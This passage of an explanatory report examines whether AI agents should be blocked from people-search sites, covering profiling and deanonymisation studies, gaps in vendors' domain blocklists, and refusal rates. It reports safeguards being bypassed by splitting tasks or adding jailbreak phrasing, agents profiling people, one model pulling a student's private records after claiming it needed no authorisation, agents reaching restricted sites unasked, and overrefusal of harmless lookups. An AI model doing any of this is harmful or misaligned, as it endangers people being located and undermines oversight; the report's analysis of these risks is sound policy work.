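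The second test covered 30 volunteers with more varied ages and occupations. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer in six minutes. The volunteers checked every finding themselves and confirmed that 92% were correct. The method therefore works on people outside computer science, although the authors say that about half of their main participants were scholars.

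The paper names mostly university and academic pages, LinkedIn, the programming site GitHub, and social media as sources, and no people-search sites. This is the best evidence that a block would do little to prevent profiling, at least for people who have much of their working lives online. It is less informative about someone like a retired bus driver in Ohio with no website and a private Facebook account. The paper doesn't report how many participants lived in the United States.

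Across four models, an average of 87% of the agent's claims about location were correct. But this category combines current location, home address and past addresses, so naming the right city would presumably count, and an agent could score 87% without finding a single street address. The percentage also leaves out anyone whose location the agent never found. People rated the sensitivity of location at 6.9 out of 7, just below health and finances, about which the agent found almost nothing.

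If a block covered only people-search sites, the main protection against profiling from other sources would be the model's own refusals, which offered very little in this study. Google's research agent refused every request, but the same family of model refused only about 3% of the time inside IcebergExplorer, which gave it the work in small pieces. The models still refused almost nothing after Chen and colleagues instructed them not to help profile private individuals. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may refuse more often, but they are also better at searching.

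People can get information about themselves deleted from scattered sources, but only slowly. The researchers helped several participants use their reports to ask the original publishers to erase pages. Some pages and their copies came down, but each publisher needed a separate request. A university or employer may also want to keep its announcement of a prize, and it has much less reason than a data broker to think it has done anything wrong.

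### From an anonymous account to a name

Agents can also start with an anonymous account and find out who owns it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an agent to identify each person by searching the web. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

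The study's best-known result, "68% recall at 90% precision", comes from separate experiments in which a system matched profiles between two sets. The system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, these people were probably easier to identify than most anonymous users, since someone who links an account to LinkedIn isn't trying hard to hide. The researchers also found it hard to separate the agent's contribution from that of the search engine it used. The same problem applies to any claim about people-search sites, because an agent that finds an address may have worked it out from scattered clues or just opened a page that listed it.

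None of these tests measured whether the agent could find a home address, but they are still relevant to whether agents should be blocked from people-search sites. Once an agent has identified an anonymous critic, an angry reader can use a people-search site to find the critic's home address. As agents get better at identifying people, the listings therefore become more dangerous to those who had relied on a pseudonym. This is a stronger reason to take the listings down than to block only agents.

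### What a block would still change

Blocking people-search sites would do very little to stop an agent from compiling someone's life history. It would probably make it much harder to find the current address of a private person who rents and posts little online. It would make almost no difference for people whose addresses appear on their own websites, as Melissa Hortman's did.

Some attackers don't need a home address. In the Docusearch case, Liam Youens killed Amy Boyer as she left work, and many employers name their staff online. A routine like the one IcebergExplorer inferred could be just as dangerous, because it indicates when someone will be in a particular place.

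Blocking these sites could make addresses more expensive to find, even if an agent could eventually find the same ones without them. Simple lookups for 1,000 names cost about $30 in search fees. At the price Chen and colleagues report, investigating the same people would cost up to $3,000. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built would cost $16,000 at its lower level of spending and $70,000 at its higher one. Those investigations find far more than an address, so an agent that looked only for addresses should cost less. But the added cost would probably still matter to someone intimidating large numbers of jurors or police officers.

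This protection may not last, because AI is getting cheaper quickly. If prices fell to a tenth of today's level, investigating 1,000 people would cost between $300 and $7,000. A block would then mainly protect addresses that an agent can't find elsewhere at any price, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies appears to have tested the same agent on the same people with and without people-search sites. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit several hundred American adults who broadly resemble the population, including renters, people who have recently moved and people with little online presence. They would give the agent each person's name, approximate age and state, and ask for a current street address under three sets of rules:

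- The agent may use any site.
- The agent may not open people-search sites, and its search results leave them out.
- The agent may not open the sites, but it can still see excerpts from them in search results.

The third condition would show how much of the benefit disappears if a company blocks the pages but not the excerpts. The researchers could also give people an ordinary search engine and half an hour, to measure what the agent adds to a search by hand. The agent would have to start each attempt without access to addresses from earlier ones. The researchers would delete the results after volunteers had checked them.

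Ideally, researchers would test every volunteer under all the rules, because with separate groups of 100 people, a fall from 60 correct addresses to 50 could easily be chance. They should also repeat the test with different budgets, since a block that works against an agent with $1 to spend may fail against one with $50. Paleka and colleagues' agent improved from 55% to 78% when it could spend more.

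Tests should count wrong addresses separately. An agent without people-search sites might report that it can't find someone, which would be safe, or it might guess and send an angry person to a stranger's door. A block that reduced correct addresses from 60 to 20 but raised wrong ones from 10 to 30 would protect some people while endangering others.

If a block reduced the number of correct addresses only from 60 to 55, it would be hard to justify the trouble it causes for survivors and families. If the number fell to ten, supporters would have a strong argument, at least for people who aren't already easy to find. The researchers would need to choose the sites to block before they started, and any site they missed could make a block seem less useful than a complete one would be.

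## How well lists of blocked or allowed sites hold

A company that uses a list to block people-search sites will probably miss some. How much that matters depends on which of the agent's tools use the list and how many other sites show the same person's address.

### How software matches a page to a list

A developer who builds a product on Claude can restrict its search tool with one of two lists. `blocked_domains` excludes results from the listed sites, while `allowed_domains` excludes results from all other sites. Anthropic rejects any request that uses both, so a developer can't allow a large site and then block one part of it.

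Under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for the domain example.com also covers subdomains such as docs.example.com, so one entry is enough for a people-search site that gives each state its own subdomain. For searches, an entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog, to cover only part of a site. But the fetch tool, which retrieves whole pages, compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. If a developer blocks a newspaper's property-sales section by its path in both tools, the section disappears from search results but the agent can still fetch its pages. If the same entry were on an allowlist, the agent would be unable to fetch those pages.

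OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar filter that accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. It works only in the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers. Google's reference page says developers can exclude up to 2,000 domains by default when Gemini uses Google Search. Either limit would cover the 13 sites that Consumer Reports selected. Neither would cover all 2,024 brokers that He and colleagues counted, although many of those are bulk sellers with no public directory to block.

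A developer can also lose a list by switching model providers. Posit, a software company, makes a package that lets developers swap one company's model for another. Posit's *tool_web_search* warns that providers silently ignore settings they don't support, and shows allowlist support for Claude and OpenAI but not for Google. Someone who moved an agent from Claude to Gemini would therefore lose the allowlist without seeing an error message.

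Even a supported blocklist setting may not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains had appeared among the search tool's sources in 13 of 213 tests. Other runs produced five or 65 such cases. A respondent couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in two or three later runs. It was unclear whether the model had read the blocked pages or the tool had only listed them. This is weak evidence of a fault in OpenAI's filter, but a good reason to test a blocklist repeatedly before relying on it.

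### What products block by default

Companies that sell finished agents add their own lists. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the browser extension can't open adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and it asks permission before opening financial sites. Anthropic also forbids it to gather or scrape images of faces. The company says it has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them.

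The categories Anthropic names don't include people-search sites, but it gives adult and pirated content as examples, so the full list may be longer. Anthropic "strongly" advises users not to use the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information, but it leaves the decision to them, and a stalker has no reason to follow the advice.

OpenAI has been less specific about which sites it blocks. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early browsing agent that could not open websites that might enable activities OpenAI's policies forbid. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar restriction on "certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities". Neither document names people-search sites, which are legal businesses and would fit that description poorly. To protect other people's privacy, OpenAI relied mainly on training the model to refuse.

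When Microsoft released a preview of an agent in its Edge browser in October 2025, the agent could open only a curated list of sites unless the user approved others. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) also describes a global blocklist of sites that are unsafe for the agent to read, which the company can update within hours. "Unsafe" mainly means dangerous to the user, for instance because a page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A people-search site endangers someone other than the user, so it could easily be left off the blocklist.

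Google's Chrome agent has separate settings for allowed and blocked sites. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* explains them to administrators but notes that the agent isn't yet available to the users they manage.

None of this documentation shows that a major agent blocks people-search sites as a category. The four companies don't publish their full lists, so some of these sites may be on them. Anyone with access to the agents could test this by asking each one to open the 13 sites in the Consumer Reports study, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

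Anthropic's existing rules offer a precedent for a block. Most of its restrictions on browsing agents protect the user, but the rules on pirated content and images of faces protect other people. Anthropic already accepts responsibility for strangers' faces, so it would find it hard to argue that it has no responsibility for their home addresses.

Employers can add their own lists to some of these products. Anthropic lets an organisation's owner use a single list to block sites in both the Chrome extension and the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner, but Claude's tools don't work on it. A block on people-search sites could work the same way, so that a user could view a listing but the agent could not read it.

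Products differ on whether a block or an approval wins when a site is on both lists, so administrators need to check. In Microsoft's business product, a block overrides an approval, according to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* describes the opposite order for Chrome's general site controls. An administrator who copied both lists from Microsoft's product to Chrome could accidentally allow a site that had been blocked.

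### One agent, several routes

An agent may be able to reach the same address through a search tool, a page fetcher, a browser, code, or a database connector. These tools often have separate controls, so a list that covers one may not cover the others.

In Claude's version for government agencies, an administrator can limit which sites the agent may contact. Anthropic says this list covers page fetching and the commands the agent uses to run code, but not web search or connectors. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that in another version of its desktop app, which has a similar arrangement, search runs on the servers of whichever company supplies the model, where a list on the user's computer doesn't apply.

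An administrator could approve five work sites and assume that the agent can read nothing else, while search results still bring in text from the whole web. If a company connects its own search server to the app, each search can return up to ten results with excerpts of up to 600 characters, which is more than enough to include a street address.

Anthropic also maintains a blocklist for page fetching. In the desktop app's coding mode, the software checks with Anthropic whether a domain is on this list before fetching a page, and it doesn't fetch anything if it can't complete the check. But administrators can turn off the check, and the app's mode for general office work doesn't perform it. Anthropic's description of the check doesn't include what kinds of site are on the list.

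Code needs its own limits because a program can request a web page without using the agent's search or fetch tool. Anthropic's *Tools* describes a developer toolkit in which search, fetching and running commands are all on by default, but the site lists apply only to search and fetching. The developer has to restrict commands separately. In July 2025, OpenAI let the command line in ChatGPT's agent download only images, certain datasets and associated information. Limits on code can also leave the other tools unrestricted. *Code sandbox*, from Cassidy, a company that sells agents to businesses, warns customers that its network limits on code don't affect search, fetching or connectors.

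Connectors are the hardest route to cover with a list of websites, because the agent queries a company's database directly instead of visiting a website. Versium, which sells marketing data, offers a connector that lets an agent add phone numbers, email addresses and other addresses to a customer's records. ZoomInfo, which sells business contacts, has one that lets Claude, ChatGPT or Perplexity look up companies and the people who work there.

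A connector can let a paying customer's agent look people up in a bulk seller's data. ZoomInfo's data is mostly about people's jobs, so it is a poor substitute for a people-search site, but a broker with home addresses could build the same kind of connector. AI companies have some control because they choose which connectors to promote. ZoomInfo advertises one-click installation from Claude's connector marketplace, and Anthropic could refuse to list a connector that returns strangers' home addresses. However, customers who can add their own connectors wouldn't need the marketplace.

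Agents may also get around a restriction without anyone asking them to. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Early Rogue AI Agent Activity* that agents had reached restricted parts of the web through a third-party service.

Because of these gaps, the company that supplies the agent is better placed than its customers to enforce a block. An employer can send office traffic through a filter, as Google advises for anyone who needs stronger controls than Chrome's lists. But that filter can't remove a listing from the results of a search that runs on somebody else's servers. The supplier can apply one list to search, fetching, the browser and code, and it can check what connectors return.

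### Networks of sites and county records

Even if every tool uses the same list, someone has to keep it complete. A people-search company can run many websites and start another very cheaply. Krebs on Security traced one email address connected with the founders of Radaris to 137 domains. Not all were people-search sites, since the founders had also sold phone cards and run dating services. But Krebs on Security also found other email addresses used by one founder in the registration records of "an entire fleet of people-search websites".

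A blocklist entry for Radaris would cover its subdomains but not its sister sites. To find those, the person maintaining the list would have to investigate who owns each site, much as Krebs on Security did. If all 137 domains had been people-search sites, the network alone would have exceeded OpenAI's limit of 100.

People-search companies probably start new sites to have more chances to appear when someone searches for a name, not to avoid blocklists. If agents became an important source of customers and agent makers began blocking the sites, avoiding blocklists would become a second reason. A list that was nearly complete when installed could then quickly become outdated.

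Government record sites raise a different problem, because an AI company may know about them and still not want to block them. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and many publish property records online. A tenant might use a county's site to check a landlord or to find the office's opening hours. Blocking all these sites would require thousands of entries, since Claude's web tools accept wildcards only after the domain name. The allowlist in Claude's government version accepts patterns, but Anthropic warns that the desktop app ignores a pattern that covers all of .gov.

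A county's property-owner search pages may share a domain with its other pages, and Claude's fetch tool can't block only part of a site. An agent barred from a list of people-search sites can therefore still reach property deeds.

### The chance that one listing stays open

Suppose Tolliver's address appears on *k* people-search sites, and a list blocks each one independently with probability *c*. The list then blocks all of them with probability *c*<sup>*k*</sup>, so at least one stays open with probability 1 − *c*<sup>*k*</sup>.

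| Sites that show the address | Each blocked with 90% probability | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 39% | 5% |

If a list catches nine sites in ten, someone who appears on 20 sites still has an 88% chance of being exposed on at least one. To get that chance below 5%, the list would have to miss fewer than about one site in 390. Nobody has published a figure for how many sites any company's list would catch, so the table shows what a list would need to achieve, not how existing lists perform.

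The formula makes a blocklist look worse than it is if the sites it misses come in groups. One company often owns several brands. Privacy Bee's *Understanding Non-Compliant Data Brokers*, published by a firm that sells data removal, lists four well-known people-search brands under one owner. Another vendor's guide, Codamail's *People Search & Background Check Sites*, cites reports that opting out of one site also removes people from its sister sites. Someone who finds one of these brands may well find the rest.

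For example, suppose that 20 sites belong to five owners with four sites each, and that the list's maintainer knows about either all of an owner's sites or none. If the maintainer has a 90% chance of knowing about each owner, the chance that at least one site stays open falls from 88% to 41%. If one company owned all 20, the chance would be 10%. The true chance is probably between these figures and the formula's, since an owner's smaller sites can be hard to connect to its main one, as with the Radaris network.

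The formula also assumes that a list is equally likely to include every site, but lists are much more likely to include famous ones. This makes less difference than it might seem. If a list is certain to include 19 sites and has an 80% chance of including an obscure twentieth, the average chance of inclusion is 99% and the chance of missing a site is 20%, compared with 18% in the table.

A listing that the agent can still open may be out of date, show only a town, or hide the street behind a paywall. If half of the listings gave a correct street address that the agent could read, its chance of finding one among 20 listings would be 64% when the blocklist catches 90% of sites and about 10% when it catches 99%. But removing blocked sites from search results moves the remaining ones up, so the agent is more likely to notice any that the blocklist missed.

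A company should care much more about how many people a missed site covers than about how many sites its blocklist misses. The same list applies to every name in a bulk lookup, so one gap can be enough. If an agent is given 1,000 names and the list misses a site that covers most American adults, the agent can look up nearly all of them there. If the list misses only a few small sites, most of the 1,000 people may be safe.

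Deleting a person's listings makes a blocklist more effective because fewer sites then need to be blocked. Consumer Reports found that requests sent by hand removed 70% of listings. If Tolliver got herself off 14 of 20 sites, the chance that an agent could still reach at least one of the other six would be 47% with a list that blocks 90% of sites, and 6% with one that blocks 99%. These chances would be higher if the sites that ignore removal requests were also the ones missing from the blocklist, which seems likely for small or foreign companies. Deleted listings may also return. Krebs on Security found complaints that Radaris had restored records a few months after removing them.

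### Allowlists

An allowlist doesn't need updating to block new sites, because the agent can open only approved ones. If a people-search company launches ten new sites overnight, the agent can't open any of them until someone approves them. In the business product that Microsoft describes, an agent with an empty allowlist can't browse at all.

An allowlist stops the agent from exploring the web. The organiser of the school reunion might want it to compare restaurants, read a local paper and find a village hall's website. Nobody could list all of those sites in advance, and OpenAI's search filter would accept only 100 of them. An allowlist works much better for an agent with one job, such as filing expenses or booking travel with approved companies. Anthropic recommends that organisations start with a restrictive allowlist in Chrome and expand it as they gain experience, mainly to protect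 their own data.

A list of allowed sites could even help with removing personal data. A company could build an agent that opens only people-search sites and their removal forms, checks that each user is the person listed, and does nothing else. Its general-purpose agent could then stay off those sites. A survivor would still have an agent to do the tedious work of removal, but she would have to use a separate product and prove who she is.

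Users can make an allowlist less strict by approving more sites. The Edge preview worked this way by default, though users who wanted more control could choose to approve every site themselves. But people may learn to ignore frequent requests for approval. OpenAI raised this concern about warnings when it considered restricting agents to well-known sites to keep links from leaking users' data, according to Stan Ventures' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Link Access After Data Leak Risk*. It also objected that well-known sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so the software has to check where a link ends up as well as where it starts. Claude's desktop app checks the destination of each redirect when it fetches a page.

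Users who can approve sites can approve a people-search site, so this kind of allowlist is a default block, not a fixed ban. Administrators can also turn an allowlist into a blocklist. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* explains that they can allow every site with a single asterisk and then block specific ones.

A compromise between the two kinds of list is to check what a page contains instead of where it is. Software could look for the typical layout of a people-search listing, with a name, an age, past addresses and possible relatives, and withhold the page from the model. This would catch a new site on its first day, as well as search excerpts and records from a connector. Microsoft's Edge preview did something similar when it paused the agent on pages that seemed to involve email, banking or health. The check would also make mistakes, such as withholding an obituary from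 a genealogist because it gives a name, an age and a list of relatives.

### Barriers that the sites set up

People-search sites could keep agents out even if the AI company has no list of blocked sites. They can forbid automated visits in their terms, ask visitors to solve a captcha, or publish a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of a site. Known Agents, a company that tracks AI visitors, found in November 2026 that 7% of the top 1,000 websites used robots.txt to turn away ChatGPT's agent (*What is ChatGPT Agent?*). It gave no separate figure for people-search sites.

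These barriers depend heavily on the agent's cooperation. A robots.txt file is only a request. Anthropic forbids Claude in Chrome from bypassing captchas and holds users responsible for obeying each site's terms on automated access, but another company might do neither. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* explains that some sites can't detect an agent working in an ordinary browser, because it can look like a person using Chrome.

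The sites also have mixed motives for blocking agents. A people-search company wants to stop competitors from copying its whole database, so it has good reason to limit visitors who open thousands of pages. It has much less reason to turn away a subscriber's agent. It might also block agents from its website while selling them the same addresses through a paid connector. A site's barriers therefore protect the people it lists only when doing so also serves its business.

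Rules on what an agent may do can also get in the way of removals. If a site puts a captcha on its opt-out form, an agent that follows Anthropic's rule has to stop and ask the user to solve it. According to Krebs on Security, Radaris required people to create an account before they could use its automated removal process, which could mean giving the company details it didn't already have. Claude in Chrome also isn't allowed to enter sensitive data, so the user may have to complete part of the form by hand, depending on what counts as sensitive.

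### Agents that carry no vendor's list

These lists apply only in products that include them. Developers who use an AI company's tools directly usually get no list of people-search sites unless they write one. For example, in one of OpenAI's interfaces for building agents, a search uses no domain filter if the developer leaves the field empty.

No company's blocklist applies to people who run an open-weight model on their own computer with their own browsing software. They can install one, but someone who wants to find a woman in hiding won't. A law requiring AI companies to block people-search sites would apply to the companies that publish these models, but it would be very hard to enforce against someone who has already downloaded and changed a copy.

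Such an agent still has to find the listings. If it pays for a commercial search service, that service could leave people-search sites out of the results it sells to agents, and the block would work whichever model the agent ran on. The agent's owner could still switch to a service that didn't filter, or send the agent straight to a known site. This takes some technical skill, but someone with 1,000 names to look up would need to set this up only once.

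## How well a model can judge why someone is being looked up

Unlike a blocklist, which applies the same rule to every user, a model can allow a lookup for one user and refuse it for another, but only if something in its input distinguishes them.

Suppose Marian Tolliver asks an agent which people-search sites show her current address. Her former partner opens an account in her name and sends the same question. The model receives identical text, so it is exactly as likely to help him as to help her. Better training can't solve this, because nothing in the request shows which of them sent it. The company running the agent would have to find that out some other way, such as through an identity check.

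When the wording does differ, how much a model can learn from a message depends on how often each kind of user sends it. If one lookup in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful users send a particular message three times as often as honest ones, the chance that its sender means harm rises to about three in 1,000. If both groups send it equally often, the chance stays at one in 1,000. A threat is strong evidence of harmful intent because hardly any honest user makes one. Anyone can type a good reason, so giving one is only weak evidence of honest intent.

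Models also differ in how readily they accept what users tell them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of the model, it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, the previous release.

### Harmless parts of a harmful search

A user can also hide a purpose by never giving the model the whole task. The clearest recent test comes from computer security. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to produce working attacks. In ten sessions, its testers made some progress by splitting the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. The safeguards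 blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the ten sessions still produced no working attack, and the other four needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps.

Splitting the task was hard in that case because combining the parts took expertise. Searching for a person takes much less expertise. Confirming where someone works and telling apart two people with the same name are ordinary tasks for an agent, and a stalker can combine the answers himself.

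Splitting a profiling job into small tasks doesn't keep every model from refusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely refused the small tasks it received from the profiling agent IcebergExplorer, but Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o refused 30% of the time.

### Asking a chatbot for an address

Four chatbots refused to give Sherman a home address in January 2026: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI. Claude explained that giving out the address would share private information without the person's consent.

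Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Gemini named several people-search sites and described what they offered. ChatGPT listed types of sources, including people-search services and property records, but didn't name any sites. He thought ChatGPT's answer was slightly better, because Gemini had saved the user a step. But when he then asked ChatGPT for the top ten people-search brokers, it named ten and repeated some of its warnings about stalking.

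ChatGPT also invited Sherman to explain why he wanted an address and offered to help judge whether his reason was appropriate. That would help an honest user who hadn't thought to give a reason, but it would also show a dishonest user that they need to invent one. Sherman gave no name or reason, so his test doesn't show whether the models would treat a process server and an ex-partner differently.

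In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested a much wider range of requests, many with an obviously harmful aim. Between March and May 2026, Hussain gave the free public version of ChatGPT 110 requests, 55 in plain language and 55 using known tricks for getting around safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the plain requests (60%) and 40 of those that used tricks (73%). The two sets described different scenarios, so the tricks may not explain the gap.

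Seventeen of the requests concerned targeting individuals, such as profiling someone from a name and a city or identifying the owner of an anonymous account. ChatGPT helped with 12 of them (71%), counting both plain and disguised requests. It answered one plain request by describing how to combine public records, social media and data broker listings to infer where a person lived and what their daily routine was.

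In three cases, ChatGPT declined but then supplied code for a narrower version of Hussain's request, which Hussain still considered harmful. Two automated classifiers that researchers use to score such tests rated these responses as mostly harmless, so a company that counts refusals with software could overestimate how much its model withholds.

The 60% figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps stalkers, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to find out what the product could produce, and they ranged from camera networks to propaganda. Hussain ran each plain request once unless ChatGPT refused it, and graded the answers alone, although two AI models mostly agreed with the grades. Still, the results show that a model can fail even when it doesn't have to guess the purpose. Hussain attributes this to ChatGPT often treating surveillance as a routine technical problem.

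### Why agents refuse less

Both of those tests used chatbots, and a model's refusals as a chatbot are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent. *AgentHarm* (2024) tested models on harmful tasks for agents that can use tools. GPT-4o and the Claude models tested refused more often when the tasks were rewritten so that a model could answer in words alone. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap for browser agents.

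In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools. Every model refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%, while that of Gemma 4 12B, the least affected, fell from 93.5% to 78%.

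The researchers changed one thing at a time to find the cause. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Giving it the tools reduced refusals, even when the instructions told it to reply in words, and telling it to act reduced them further. The researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activity, but a request had to look considerably more harmful before a model with tools would refuse it.

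That could be a serious problem for address lookups, which usually look mild. A request just suspicious enough for a chatbot to decline may not stop an agent. This is an inference, since the experiment used plainly harmful tasks and fairly small models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible.

Web access seems to have a similar effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that small models refused less once they could retrieve pages, and that safety instructions restored only some of the refusals. Chen and colleagues saw this with requests to profile their 30 consenting researchers. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests and Qwen3 Coder refused 97%, but neither refused any with it. The models refused more when they had less accurate information to give. Almost everything they said about these people without search was wrong, whereas 71%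 of GPT-4o's statements with search were right. Google's research agent refused every time, so web access doesn't inevitably make models comply.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a model with access to a student database retrieved a student's private details twice, after stating without any basis that it needed no authorisation. All five models in the study refused a related chat request for a student's academic history, but that request mentioned avoiding the normal procedure, which made it easier to recognise as improper.

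Browsing agents see many websites through a graphical user interface (GUI), with windows and buttons. In Anthropic's pilot tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with some kinds of misuse in a GUI that it rarely or never assisted in text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*.

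### How often current agents refuse

Some agents now refuse most plainly harmful tasks. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of harmful tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any. Anthropic's September 2026 tests used 112 malicious computer tasks, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Mythos 5.1 refused 86% and Opus 5 refused 94%. The two sets of tests differ, so these figures don't measure progress. Anthropic gives no separate rate for surveillance, and it ran its tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products.

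Refusing a single request is easier than staying firm through a conversation. When Anthropic had another model play a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, Mythos 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Across subjects, reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site improved the results. More promisingly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model raises concerns earlier than previous ones, for example by asking what something is for before starting work on it.

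Tasks that sound like research may not prompt a refusal. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent partly redacted interviews with scientists, and it correctly identified at least nine of 33 people. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the researchers hadn't tried to get around any safeguards.

### Refusing too much and reading too much

Models also refuse harmless questions about people. *ToolSmith* (2026) describes GPT-5 declining to identify people or state a researcher's affiliation, even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure. These refusals counted as wrong answers, and on some tests GPT-5 scored below much smaller models. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5 refused, but an agent that refused such questions would be of little use to a reporter checking a name.

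Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests in its test when it ran without added instructions, and 0.34% with the consumer site's instructions. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%. But the test's requests, which cover 16 subjects, are all either clearly harmful or clearly benign. Lookups of private people are often neither, so error rates for them would probably be higher.

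A company can usually reduce one kind of error, helping with malicious requests or refusing permitted ones, by accepting more of the other. In Anthropic's coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. A better model can improve this trade-off. Mythos 5.1 refused almost as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones.

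Refusal counts also don't measure what an agent reads while it is helping. All ten agents in *PrivacyPeek* (2026) collected data that their task didn't require, at rates from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more. An agent that agrees to confirm the home town of a user's date might therefore also read the date's street address and relatives' names, which matters if it later repeats them.

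None of these tests measures the judgment that open access depends on. To measure it, researchers would need to give browsing agents pairs of lookups for the same person, one from a legitimate user and one from someone dangerous, and vary how much each user reveals. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI for open-source intelligence and related work. They found no standard benchmark for comparing the systems, and found that researchers had tested agents only in benign conditions.

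### Why most refusals would hit legitimate users

Even if a model had good judgment, most of the people it refused would have harmless reasons for the lookup, because so few lookups are likely to be harmful. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose users ask for 100,000 lookups, of which 100 are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of the harmful lookups and 5% of the others. It would stop 90 harmful lookups and refuse 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

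A perfect ban would stop the remaining ten harmful lookups, but it would also refuse another 94,905 legitimate ones, or about 9,490 for each additional harmful lookup stopped. The model refuses about 56 legitimate lookups for each harmful one it stops.

Let *p* be the share of lookups that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful lookups that the model refuses, and *f* the share of legitimate lookups that it refuses. Replacing the model with a ban that stops every lookup would block (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *r*)*p*) more legitimate lookups for each additional harmful one stopped. In each row below, only the listed assumption changes.

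| Assumption | Share of refusals that hit legitimate users | Legitimate lookups refused per harmful one the model stops | Extra legitimate lookups refused per extra harmful one a ban stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 98% | 56 | 9,490 |
| 1 lookup in 100 is harmful | 85% | 6 | 940 |
| 1 lookup in 10,000 is harmful | 99.8% | 556 | 94,990 |
| Model wrongly refuses 0.5% | 85% | 6 | 9,940 |
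| Model refuses half of harmful lookups | 99% | 100 | 1,898 |
| Model refuses 5% of both kinds | 99.9% | 999 | 999 |

The case for a ban depends heavily on the share of lookups that are harmful, which is also the number people know least about. The case is stronger if the model misses many harmful lookups, and slightly weaker if it wrongly refuses fewer legitimate ones.

In the last row, the model can't distinguish the two groups, as with Tolliver and an ex-partner who copies her words. It is in effect refusing one request in 20 at random. Either the model or a ban would then block 999 legitimate lookups for each harmful one stopped.

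The best policy also depends on how many wrongful refusals someone would accept to stop one harmful lookup. In the original example, someone who would accept only 50 should let every lookup through, someone who would accept 1,000 should prefer the model's judgment, and someone who would accept 10,000 should prefer the ban.

People will disagree about that number partly because the results of a harmful lookup can range from an unwanted letter to a murder. If one harmful lookup in 1,000 led to an attack, the ban would refuse about 9.5 million more legitimate lookups for each additional attack it prevented. If one in ten did, the figure would be about 95,000. Both figures assume that the attacker wouldn't search by hand instead. A wrongful refusal may delay most people by only a few minutes, but it does more harm to a survivor who was relying on the agent to check her listings.

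The company can set different policies for different kinds of request. Suppose one in five requests for a long list of home addresses were harmful and the model's error rates stayed the same. Compared with letting the model judge these requests, banning them would block only 38 more legitimate ones for each additional harmful one stopped. The company could reasonably ban bulk lookups and let the model judge single ones.

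The example overstates how well the model would do in one respect, because a person can ask again. If the model had a 90% chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tried five times would have a 41% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but asking again does sometimes work. When Hussain repeated 22 plain requests that had been refused, adding a standard phrase for getting around safeguards, ChatGPT helped with eight.

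### What context can add

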